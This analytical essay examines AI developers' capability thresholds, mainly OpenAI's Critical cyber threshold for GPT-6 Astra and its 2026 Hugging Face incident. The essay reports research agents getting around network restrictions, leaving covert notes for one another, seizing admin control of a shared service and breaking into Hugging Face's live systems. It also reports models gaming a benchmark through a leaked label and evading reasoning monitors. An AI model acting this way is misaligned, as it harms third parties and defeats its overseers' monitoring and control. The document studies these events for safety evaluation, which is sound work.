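No general method can sort all software into programs that have an exploitable flaw and programs that don't. Such a method would show testers what a perfect attacker could achieve, and they could compare a model with that. The limit follows from Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers any property of what programs do when they run, as long as some programs have it and others lack it. It shows that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether the program has that property.

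The reason is easiest to see with crashes. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever crash. To find out whether some program P eventually finishes or runs forever, we could write a new program that runs P inside a wrapper, so that P can't crash it, and then crashes deliberately as soon as P finishes. The new program crashes if and only if P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether any program finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

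Despite this result, people can still settle the matter for a particular program, as the seL4 developers did for many kinds of error. The result also allows for a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". Nor does it limit what a model can do to programs that really have flaws. If some input crashes a program, a long enough search through all inputs will eventually find it, but the searcher has no general way of knowing when to give up on a program that hasn't crashed yet. The theorem also strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle compute the answer, but there are far too many possible states to do so in practice.

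Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding whether any given piece of software can be exploited. Testers can still check a threshold that names twenty products or asks for "many" systems, because they can confirm an exploit by running it. The practical obstacles are choosing the targets and getting the model to perform as well as it can.

### Test scores are a lower bound

A model's score depends on how hard the testers try. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious flaw they found was 27 years old. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be.

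Suppose that one run in a thousand finds such a flaw. A tester who runs the model once will almost certainly miss it, and one who runs it fifty times still has a 95 per cent chance of missing it. A tester who misses the flaw would think the model incapable of finding it, but an attacker who pays for 2,995 runs of the same model, about $60,000 at Anthropic's prices, has a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

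Test results also depend on the model's tools and permissions. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from a version with special access for security work, called Daybreak Blue, rather than the default version that most customers use. Tests are also limited by their maximum score. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, so that test can't show how much harder the tasks would have to be before Astra failed.

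Incomplete elicitation is most damaging when a condition is universal. If a model can break into every target, and testers elicit this ability on each target 98 per cent of the time, the model will get a perfect score on a test of 59 targets only about 30 per cent of the time. On a test of 299, it will do so about once in 400 attempts. The larger sample that statisticians would ask for to support a stronger claim therefore makes it almost certain that a model that meets the condition will appear not to. Under an existential condition, extra targets only increase the chance of detecting the ability.

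Scores can also be too high. A model may have seen a published flaw and its exploit during training, so OpenAI built a benchmark of more recent flaws. Severity ratings, which matter for a threshold that mentions "all severity levels", can also be inflated. Help Net Security describes 27 findings, of which 14 had mismatched severity ratings, 13 of them overstated. However, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases. A working exploit for a previously unknown flaw is very hard to fake, so "lower bound" is the right description in those cases.

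### "Nobody reads these clauses literally"

A defender of the broad wording could reply that nobody reads it literally. People use "all" and "many" loosely, and OpenAI's safety staff would not have waited for an exploit in every program. On a looser reading, the condition can be tested. If "many" meant at least half of a defined set of hardened systems, five successes on five randomly drawn targets would be enough.

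The reply is right about how OpenAI behaved. On 1 September, OpenAI supported placing Astra at Critical with benchmarks and expert tests in which the model produced working exploits for a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Even if those two systems had been chosen at random, two successes would support only the claim that the model can break into at least about 22 per cent of targets. OpenAI evidently didn't require anything close to "all", and it was right not to.

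But if the threshold's wording allows more than one reading, the company has to choose one, and it can do so after seeing the results. OpenAI's own paraphrases of the threshold have varied. The one from 1 September has "develop ways to exploit them", while OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, has "develop new ways to exploit them". The later version sounds harder to meet, since an exploit that uses a familiar technique might not count. The change was probably only stylistic, but whether a model meets the threshold shouldn't depend on which summary someone reads.

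The Michael Dukakis Institute, a US policy institute, credits OpenAI with disclosing "unusually well", including facts against its own interest. But it objects that OpenAI still sets the Critical threshold and the scale it belongs to, and also judges whether a model has reached it. In September, OpenAI used that discretion cautiously. Another developer with the same wording and the same results, but with a competitor about to launch, could decide that two systems aren't "many" and that the attacks weren't "novel", and the threshold's wording wouldn't prove it wrong.

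## How are "novel" and "hardened" tested?

Testers have to judge novelty against what people already know, and hardening against the attacks that defenders have prepared for, so they can't assess either by examining the model alone. That knowledge and those defenses change over time, so a test that a company fixes in advance may no longer measure the right thing when a new model arrives.

### Why a benchmark is a poor test of novelty

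A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of marking the answers. Testers usually know which answers are correct because somebody has already solved the tasks. This works well for known threats. In its September 2026 system card (safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI tests for High biological capability partly by comparing the model's scores with scientists' scores. On one set of virology questions, 36 experts had averaged 22 per cent, and OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 31 per cent, a score that about one expert in five reached. Testers cannot recruit a similar group to set the pass mark for inventing a threat that has never existed.

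The marking can also penalise novelty. ExploitGym, one of the cyber benchmarks OpenAI used, tests models on 869 known flaws, and an attempt counts only if an AI judge confirms that the model exploited the intended one. This stops models from taking shortcuts, but a model that got in through a flaw nobody knew about would get no credit.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is hard to interpret as evidence of novelty because Astra could have relied on its memory of published flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw the testers had described, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control of the program. While working on OpenAI's refreshed version, which uses more recent flaws, Astra found and used two zero-days. That is better evidence of novelty than any score on the benchmark, but the test was designed to measure something else.

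OpenAI's second route to Critical requires a "novel strategy", but even a zero-day doesn't have to involve one. A model might find an unknown flaw in a browser and exploit it with a twenty-year-old technique. A strategy also stops being novel once testers report it, so the next model to use it is doing nothing new, though it may be just as dangerous.

A company could make "novel" easier to test by tying it to a date. For example, a strategy might count as novel if three outside specialists can't find it in anything published before the test began. The specialists would still have to decide how different a strategy must be from published ones, but other people could check their reasoning.

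### Hardened against what?

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November 2026, describes an automated system that looks for flaws in Linux and repairs them. In one run, it confirmed 948 flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and generated patches for them. Each flaw would let someone with limited access to a machine gain greater control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

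Before that run, Linux had several current security measures, but it also had at least 948 flaws of this one type. Whether it was a hardened target depends on whether "hardened" describes the defences a system has or how well they work.

It is better to define "hardened" by listing the defences, as Meta does when it gives full patching as an example of a well-protected network. Defining it by how well the defences work is circular. If a hardened system is one that the best attackers can't easily break into, then a model that breaks in easily has shown that the system wasn't hardened, and its success doesn't count. A threshold with that definition would become harder to meet as models improved.

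But what counts as "fully patched" changes every month. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent Linux kernel releases. Maintainers also removed a batch of old drivers this year, along with any flaws in them. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle to deliver fixes faster, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026).

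A large number of patches doesn't prove that a system is secure. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws. Both models had a low success rate. They often closed only some of the routes to a flaw, or added code that passed the tests without fixing the cause. Companies have since released stronger models, so the results may not apply to OpenAI's Linux run. People can also catch bad patches. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme to repair open-source software, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits reviewed every security issue by hand before sending it to a project's maintainers.

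All this makes test results hard to compare. Suppose a company tests a model on twenty systems in March, and the model breaks into fifteen. The maintainers fix the flaws it found, and in September the same model breaks into only four. If "many" means at least ten, the model met the condition in March but not in September.

The September result better reflects the danger to systems that have installed the fixes, but many organisations update slowly, and the March result is a better guide for systems still without them. A company could therefore keep a frozen set of targets for comparing one model with the next, and use current versions to decide whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's Firefox benchmark uses frozen targets, since the next version of the browser already included Mozilla's fixes for all the flaws being tested.

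### OpenAI's four biological proxies

The same difficulty with novelty arises in biology, where OpenAI has published more numbers. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that the creation of completely unknown biological threats was not yet a reality, as Fortune (2025) reported. The concern then was that models would soon help novices with known threats. By September 2026, OpenAI was also testing Astra against the Critical threshold, which a model can reach by helping an expert create a novel threat.

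OpenAI can't safely ask a model to design such a threat and then test the design. It instead used four proxy evaluations, in which the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done. Three of the evaluations use unpublished data, so Astra couldn't have memorised the answers.

| What the model predicts | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold | Basis for the threshold |
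|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of variants of a virus used in gene therapy | 0.528 | 0.600 | Guidance from internal and external experts |
| Effect of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.45 | 0.75 | Internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria | 12.58 (lower is better) | 9.40 | The same, plus a statistical baseline |

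The gene-therapy score measures how well the model ranks the variants, with 1 for a perfect ranking. The protein score is the share of variation in the results that the model's predictions explain, which was 40 per cent for Astra. The coronavirus score is a composite. The evolution score penalises the model for giving a low probability to mutations that then occurred. If OpenAI averaged this penalty over the mutations and used natural logarithms, as is usual, Astra typically gave these mutations about one twenty-fourth of the probability that the threshold requires.

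Astra did not meet any of the four thresholds, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat the model as Critical. The coronavirus and evolution scores in the table come from a "helpful-only" version, which OpenAI trained not to refuse requests.

The thresholds are tentative. OpenAI says for each of the three survey-based thresholds that setting an indicative threshold "is difficult", and it expects to change its methods and thresholds as it learns more. The 14 experts could say what score would worry them, but they had no example of a model that could really help create a novel threat, so they couldn't check what such a model would score. The gene-therapy result also depends heavily on the exact threshold. If OpenAI had chosen 0.52, both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, would have passed.

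OpenAI also does not say how many of the four Critical tests a model must pass to count as Critical. It treated Astra as High after the model passed three of the four High tests, one of them only after an adjustment for refusals. If the same rule applied at Critical, a model could pass two of the four tests and remain below the threshold.

The four tests also leave out much of what the threshold describes. OpenAI lists creative ideation as another likely obstacle to developing a novel threat, but all four tests have the model predict outcomes rather than come up with ideas. None of them tests the other route to Critical, which is completing the whole engineering cycle unaided. OpenAI says it is working to cover more pathways.

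### Why OpenAI retired two older tests

OpenAI reported two earlier proxies for the last time in the same system card. In one, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target. Exactly one always did, but this was supposed to be hidden from the model. OpenAI found that some interim versions of the model had inferred it from a label in the test's software containing the phrase "single_true".

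That leak could have made a large difference, because a model that knew there was one right answer could score about 20 per cent by guessing, and the threshold was 30 per cent. Astra scored zero. If picking the right protein alone was enough for credit, Astra did worse than a model choosing one at random. Its score may therefore reflect how many proteins it chose more than its knowledge of biology.

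In the other test, the model designed DNA sequences that were compared with those from a free program called Ledidi. The threshold was to beat Ledidi 90 per cent of the time, and Astra did so 11 per cent of the time. But another AI model scored the sequences by predicting how well they would work, and none were measured in a laboratory. OpenAI worried that a model might raise its score by imitating the scoring model's mistakes, without getting better at biology.

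A survey of 20 experts had helped set both thresholds, but no survey could have fixed either problem. The replacements use real experimental results, which fixes the problem of the faulty judge, but somebody already knows the answers.

### What a proxy score supports

OpenAI argues that predicting the effects of single changes to a well-studied protein is a more constrained problem than open-ended design, so a low score may indicate limited Critical capability. This argument assumes that a model that fails the easier task will also fail the harder one, which is reasonable but not certain. OpenAI says good predictions could reduce trial and error, so an expert team with enough time might make up for poor predictions by doing more experiments. A model might also help more with ideas and planning than with prediction.

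How strongly a failure suggests that a model is below Critical depends on how often a Critical model would fail the same test. Suppose that before testing, a model has a 10 per cent chance of being Critical, and that 60 per cent of models below Critical would fail. If a Critical model would fail 20 per cent of the time, a failure lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If it would fail half the time, the chance falls only to about 8 per cent, which hardly justifies running the test. Nobody knows which of these two failure rates is closer to the true one for OpenAI's proxies.

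Failing all four tests is stronger evidence than failing one, but not four times as strong, because all four are about prediction. A model that was dangerous for some other reason could fail them all.

A pass is a good reason to investigate further and start preparing safeguards, but it doesn't show that a model can help create a novel threat. In the first version of the example, passing raises the chance that a model is Critical only from 10 to 18 per cent, because many models below Critical would also pass. ESM-2, a freely available model that works only with protein sequences, already scores 0.288 on the gene-therapy test, nearly half the threshold. A specialised program might well pass without being able to advise anyone.

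The proxies may also miss real progress. Astra scored almost the same as its predecessor on the gene-therapy test (0.528 against 0.529) and only slightly higher on the coronavirus test (0.45 against 0.43). But SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found clear gains when it asked models to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 per cent of the published performance, against 69 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. These gains may have little to do with novel threats, but they are a reason not to conclude from flat proxy scores that nothing has changed.

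### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, CB-2, depends less on the word "novel". In September 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as the point at which a model functionally replaces "rare expert talent", which the company considers the limiting factor in developing such weapons. Testers can therefore compare a model with experts without first deciding what counts as a new weapon.

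The comparison has still become harder to make. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 hadn't crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, "with some uncertainty", and about Mythos 5.2 in November.

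Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence for the November judgement. Participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another about rare earths. Graders assessed their reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said that they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

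However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated how novel its minor variations on existing work were, and cited papers that were only superficially relevant. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable of supporting literature reviews and computational analysis, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details matter.

Mythos 5.2 saved people much more time than Opus 5.5 had, but the feasibility of the best plans remained low. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model also scored 85.1 per cent on a protein-design benchmark, up from 79.1 per cent for Mythos 5.1. It makes sense to give feasibility the most weight, since a plan that won't work isn't very dangerous, however quickly people can produce it. But the feasibility scores are opinions, because testing them would require building the weapon.

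Mowshowitz agreed that the model probably hadn't crossed the threshold, but wanted Anthropic to say what higher number would have changed its decision. Mowshowitz also expected some future model to overcome these weaknesses suddenly, and was "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

AI capabilities have jumped suddenly in cybersecurity. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Anthropic had written that the model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, Mythos Preview succeeded in most of its attempts at the same experiment. Anyone relying on the older model's exploit score would have had almost no warning of this jump.

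Biology may not follow the same pattern, since software gives a model immediate feedback and laboratory experiments don't. But we can't rule out a jump from the trend in Anthropic's scores. If Anthropic announced that a feasibility score of 5 out of 10 would trigger its safeguards, outsiders would at least know how far a score of 3 was from the trigger. The next model could still score 8, so the company would need the safeguards ready before testing it.

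## Did OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold trigger in time in 2026?

OpenAI declared its Critical cyber threshold met on 1 September 2026, two days before it released the model in question, GPT-6 Astra. But the declaration came seven weeks after two other OpenAI models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

### Warning signs and the intrusion

In May and June, OpenAI trained several research models that it didn't plan to release. Some of their tasks turned out to be impossible because they required files from the internet, which the models had no access to. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, some agents (copies of a model working on a task with tools) kept looking for a way around the restriction, and by 26 May they had found one. They also left notes for one another in a shared software service. An internal team noticed some of this around the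 same time.

On 27 June OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a run of ExploitGym, the benchmark of known flaws, and saw that agents were using the message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and the next day responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. Agents had done this through a flaw unknown to the service's maker. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes it had found and told the maker about the flaw on 6 July. It restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response didn't know about the message board, although other staff had seen it in May and June.

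By 8 July agents were back on the internet. From 11 to 13 July they broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. They ran code on 41 servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July and disclosed its role the next day.

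Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI largely accepts this. It wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, though its technical report, published the same day, used "could have". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called watching agents' logs closely "101 of agent monitoring" (quoted in Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

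The research model was responsible for most of the intrusion. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a newly released model that OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity, reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private data. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it gave no rating for the research model and promised a review under the Preparedness Framework after its investigation.

Astra was not involved, but a different internal model from the same family took part in a separate breach of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. It regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI points out that this model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. That difference is relevant to how the model behaved, but less relevant to what Astra was able to do.

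### From the intrusion to the release

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 21 July | Disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the research model |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
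| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

OpenAI's two-week pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the newest models intended for release. OpenAI hasn't said when the pause began, but if the two weeks were over when OpenAI reported them on 18 August, it began by 4 August, before OpenAI had reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI later wrote that it paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its infrastructure. So the intrusion, not the threshold, probably caused the pause.

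The threshold did have an effect on 7 August, when OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring all of Astra's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration.

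Some coverage dated the designation too early. Forlini reported on 18 August that OpenAI had determined that Astra presented a Critical risk, but OpenAI's post that day said only that Astra "may" meet the threshold.

### The evidence on Astra

The strongest evidence came from two tests against real products. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and let it use up to 64 subagents (helper copies of itself). The experts supervised Astra for safety but could not offer ideas or steer its research.

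One target was a widely used browser. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra found several previously unknown flaws in it and combined them into a working exploit in 29 hours. The experts then realised that this version lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the public release, and Astra did so in 12 more hours. The other target was a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

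OpenAI also compared Astra with Sol on several benchmarks. The security company Irregular ran two of the tests below, FrontierCyber and CyScenarioBench.

| Test | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber: attacks on real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber's seven "Elite" challenges | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench: long attack operations, solved at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
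| Sandbox Bench: components like those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| SRE-Bench: working out how programs function without their source code, best of four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench adds little to this, since Astra may have memorised some of the flaws in training. SRE-Bench avoids this problem by using 19 privately written programs. The flaws in Sandbox Bench are also hard to memorise, since all but one were zero-days.

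Irregular's results are the most useful check, because OpenAI didn't run the tests. Astra's successes on FrontierCyber included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let someone who hadn't logged in read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

### Did the evidence meet the wording?

OpenAI didn't say which route Astra had taken to the Critical level, though OpenAI's plain-language summary follows the first route. The table compares that route with the published evidence.

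| Words in the clause | Evidence on Astra | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "functional zero-day exploits" | Working exploits for unknown flaws in several products | Yes |
| "of all severity levels" | Full compromise of a browser and an operating system, but no breakdown by severity | Only if the phrase means "up to the most severe" |
| "in many" | Two hardened products, ten Sandbox Bench targets and an unstated number of products in Irregular's tests | Only on a loose reading |
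| "hardened" | Yes for OpenAI's two products, but no fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests | Depends on the definition |
| "real-world critical systems" | Widely used products, tested in a laboratory | Probably |
| "without human intervention" | No expert hints, but one request to adapt the browser exploit | Nearly |

Counting the ten Sandbox Bench targets overstates the case for "many". OpenAI says it doesn't rely on this software as its main protection, since stronger barriers surround it. If we count only the targets that OpenAI names as hardened in its expert tests, there are two.

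The disagreement over "hardened" may come from different definitions or different amounts of effort. OpenAI ran Astra at its highest setting for up to 41 hours on one target. Irregular might have seen more successes with the same effort, or OpenAI's experts might have seen none against the targets Irregular classes as fully hardened. Either way, a company that wanted to avoid the designation could have cited Irregular's finding and declared Astra still High.

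The condition triggered because OpenAI read the first route loosely. On a strict reading, this evidence could not have met the threshold, because OpenAI did not have exploits covering every severity level and two products are not "many".

The second route, novel strategies against hardened targets, fits the evidence better because Astra started the expert tests with little more than a goal. OpenAI didn't explain what was novel about the attacks and is withholding the details while some systems may remain unpatched, so outsiders can't check whether they were novel. There has been little dispute over the designation. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary that rejects several of OpenAI's claims about Astra's alignment, mostly accepts the designation.

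### In time for what?

The threshold triggered in time for Astra's release. OpenAI had 27 days between its warning and the launch, and used them to strengthen and test its safeguards. It also limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* describes. The formal designation contributed little to these precautions, because OpenAI announced it together with its judgement that the safeguards were good enough. The useful trigger was the earlier warning that OpenAI couldn't rule out Critical capability.

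Whether the safeguards are good enough is harder to judge. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Other layers of protection would have to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. One of those layers monitors the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning.

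The threshold triggered late for internal use, where the Critical safeguards also apply. Astra was already in development when OpenAI gave its first warning. OpenAI had to pause some internal work on 7 August, which shows that this work had been running without the stricter controls. Nobody outside the company knows how late the trigger was, because OpenAI hasn't said when Astra gained the ability.

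There is no sign that Astra caused harm during that time. OpenAI later built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding infrastructure when it can't solve its task. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. This is good news about Astra's behaviour, but it doesn't show that Astra was below the threshold, which concerns what a model can do.

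The order of events also meant that OpenAI's strictest rule, which halts development until it has specified safeguards, never formally applied. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work throughout August and restarted its largest run four days before it declared Astra Critical. By the time of the declaration, it considered its safeguards sufficient. OpenAI had slowed down substantially before then, so this doesn't look like evasion, but another company could avoid the halt by postponing the declaration until its safeguards were ready.

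Whether the threshold triggered before the first real-world harm depends on what counts as harm. The Hugging Face intrusion fell far short of the framework's definition of severe harm, so by that standard the threshold triggered in time. If a break-in at another company counts, it triggered too late, because the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems 27 days before the warning about Astra and 52 days before the formal designation.

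The timing requirement is stricter still, because safeguards take time to install. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and restarted its largest run 38 days later, on 28 August, with new security requirements in place. If the full set of safeguards takes roughly that long, OpenAI would have had to start by 3 June to finish before 11 July. Only the signs from May came early enough. Simpler measures would have needed much less notice. For example, if OpenAI had left its cyber tests off after the crash in early July, agents could not have used those tests to reach Hugging Face.

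### Did the July intrusion already meet the threshold?

Several critics thought OpenAI should have declared a model Critical in July. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said "it looks awfully like this internally deployed model met the critical criteria". Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought "a plain reading" would put the models at Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked if the intrusion didn't cross it.

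Johnson also saw an objection OpenAI could make. The first route requires exploits "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the July exploits included the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system. Astra later produced an exploit of that kind in OpenAI's tests. The objection doesn't apply to the second route, which doesn't mention severity.

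There is a strong case that the research model met the threshold by the second route. Its agents carried out the whole attack, from a closed test environment to another company's live systems. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, so they had, if anything, less direction than a high-level goal would give. OpenAI also used both of the disputed words, "novel" and "hardened", about the July attack. It wrote in July that the incident showed that advanced models can "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems", and added in August that autonomous agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments".

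OpenAI could still argue that it wrote those sentences to warn defenders, not to apply its framework. The agents relied partly on credentials that people had accidentally published, and using those requires neither a novel strategy nor a weakness in a hardened system. Hugging Face is also an easier target than a current browser. These points might justify a rating below Critical, but OpenAI didn't make them. Nolan reports that the company did not answer specific questions about whether the models had met the standard.

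The threshold describes what "the model" can do, but OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 subagents in the tests that led to its designation. After September, it is therefore hard to object that the July attack doesn't count because many agents worked together over several days. A stronger objection is that those agents came from separate test runs and included two models. Sol's share of the work wouldn't meet the second route by itself, because its agents mostly reused what others had found.

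Other evidence still gives reason to question Sol's High rating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published the day after the disclosure, argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could do this. In Irregular's earlier tests, Sol had found several zero-days in widely used software and mobile devices. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found that Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network. OpenAI knew that Sol was a large step forward and kept it at High, a rating it repeated on 7 August.

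The loose reading that OpenAI applied to Astra also makes its silence in July harder to defend. In July, agents used unknown flaws to break into two systems, the shared software service and Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI relied mainly on two hardened products, the browser and the operating system. These were probably better protected, which is a legitimate reason to treat the cases differently. But if two systems can count as "many", the July incident was at least enough for OpenAI to say it couldn't rule out Critical capability in the research model. It could have said so on 21 July, 17 days before it said the same about Astra.

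A Critical rating might have changed little for the research model. OpenAI stopped using the model within days and locked away its weights, which is stricter than the framework's halt on development. The rating would have mattered more for the next model, which came from a more capable family, because OpenAI's staff would have known that it needed Critical safeguards from the start.

Forlini quotes the main defence of OpenAI's response, which came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He described the slowdown as a form of pacing that companies and countries should learn to coordinate, and said that OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood what its models could do. This is a good argument for slowing down in August, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

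### Would production safeguards have prevented the intrusion?

OpenAI believes the safeguards it already used for customers would have prevented the intrusion. It had switched them off during the July tests because refusals and filters would have hidden how capable the models were. It later found that its standard instructions and software for customers could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its automatic reviewer, a separate model that checks risky actions, would have flagged many of the agents' dangerous steps.

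These results are plausible, but they come from tests that OpenAI ran after it knew what had happened. The company also says that its monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but this claim is about the monitoring it had in late August, not in July. OpenAI had used the investigation to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the incident was no longer a fair test of them. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it, and the staff who received one on 27 June let the test continue.

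Even if OpenAI is right, its claim supports the critics' case for an earlier trigger. The company had safeguards that might have worked, but didn't apply them where the harm began. Testers can measure a model's full ability while isolating and monitoring it. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as Sol.

Anthropic similarly said that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But Axios also reported that Anthropic had by then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. Guardrails that protect customers don't help much if a company removes them for testing and the test environment fails to contain the model.

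OpenAI's framework might have required some of these protections even at the High level. It calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company uses a High model widely in its own research. In February, critics said that OpenAI had skipped these safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability. The agents in July worked for days without human direction, and Johnson asked Nolan where the safeguards were now.

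## Does acting when a threshold "cannot be ruled out" solve the problem?

Acting when a capability cannot be ruled out moves the trigger earlier, because the developer no longer waits for proof that a model is dangerous. It helps less with interpreting test results, and it works badly with conditions that contain "all".

OpenAI took this approach on 7 August 2026, when it tightened its controls because it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. This reverses the burden of proof, so missing evidence becomes a reason to act rather than wait. In the town with the burglar, the council would hire watchmen unless somebody could show that he couldn't open the locks.

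Requiring action when a threshold "cannot be ruled out" doesn't fix a universal condition, because a single counterexample rules it out. If the council must act unless it can show that the burglar can't open every lock, it only has to find one lock he can't open, even if he can open the other fifty-nine. OpenAI's 2023 condition, which covered "all software projects", would have been just as easy to rule out. Under an existential condition, the developer would have to show that the model can't break into any hardened target, which is very difficult. The requirement therefore adds the most caution to existential conditions and the least to universal ones.

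### Anthropic's rule

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that each model was far enough below its thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold of concern. If the company couldn't make the case, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required it to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

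The case had four parts. Staff had to map the most likely and most serious ways a model could contribute to catastrophe, and show that they hadn't overlooked a substantial one. They had to run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They had to try to elicit those skills with the resources a realistic attacker would have, using a version without safety training. They also had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next round of tests. In a footnote, Anthropic acknowledged that for "a substantial period" it might be unable to rule out the risk from a model that was not demonstrably close to a threshold, and so might apply the safeguards anyway. It therefore expected some false alarms and was willing to accept them.

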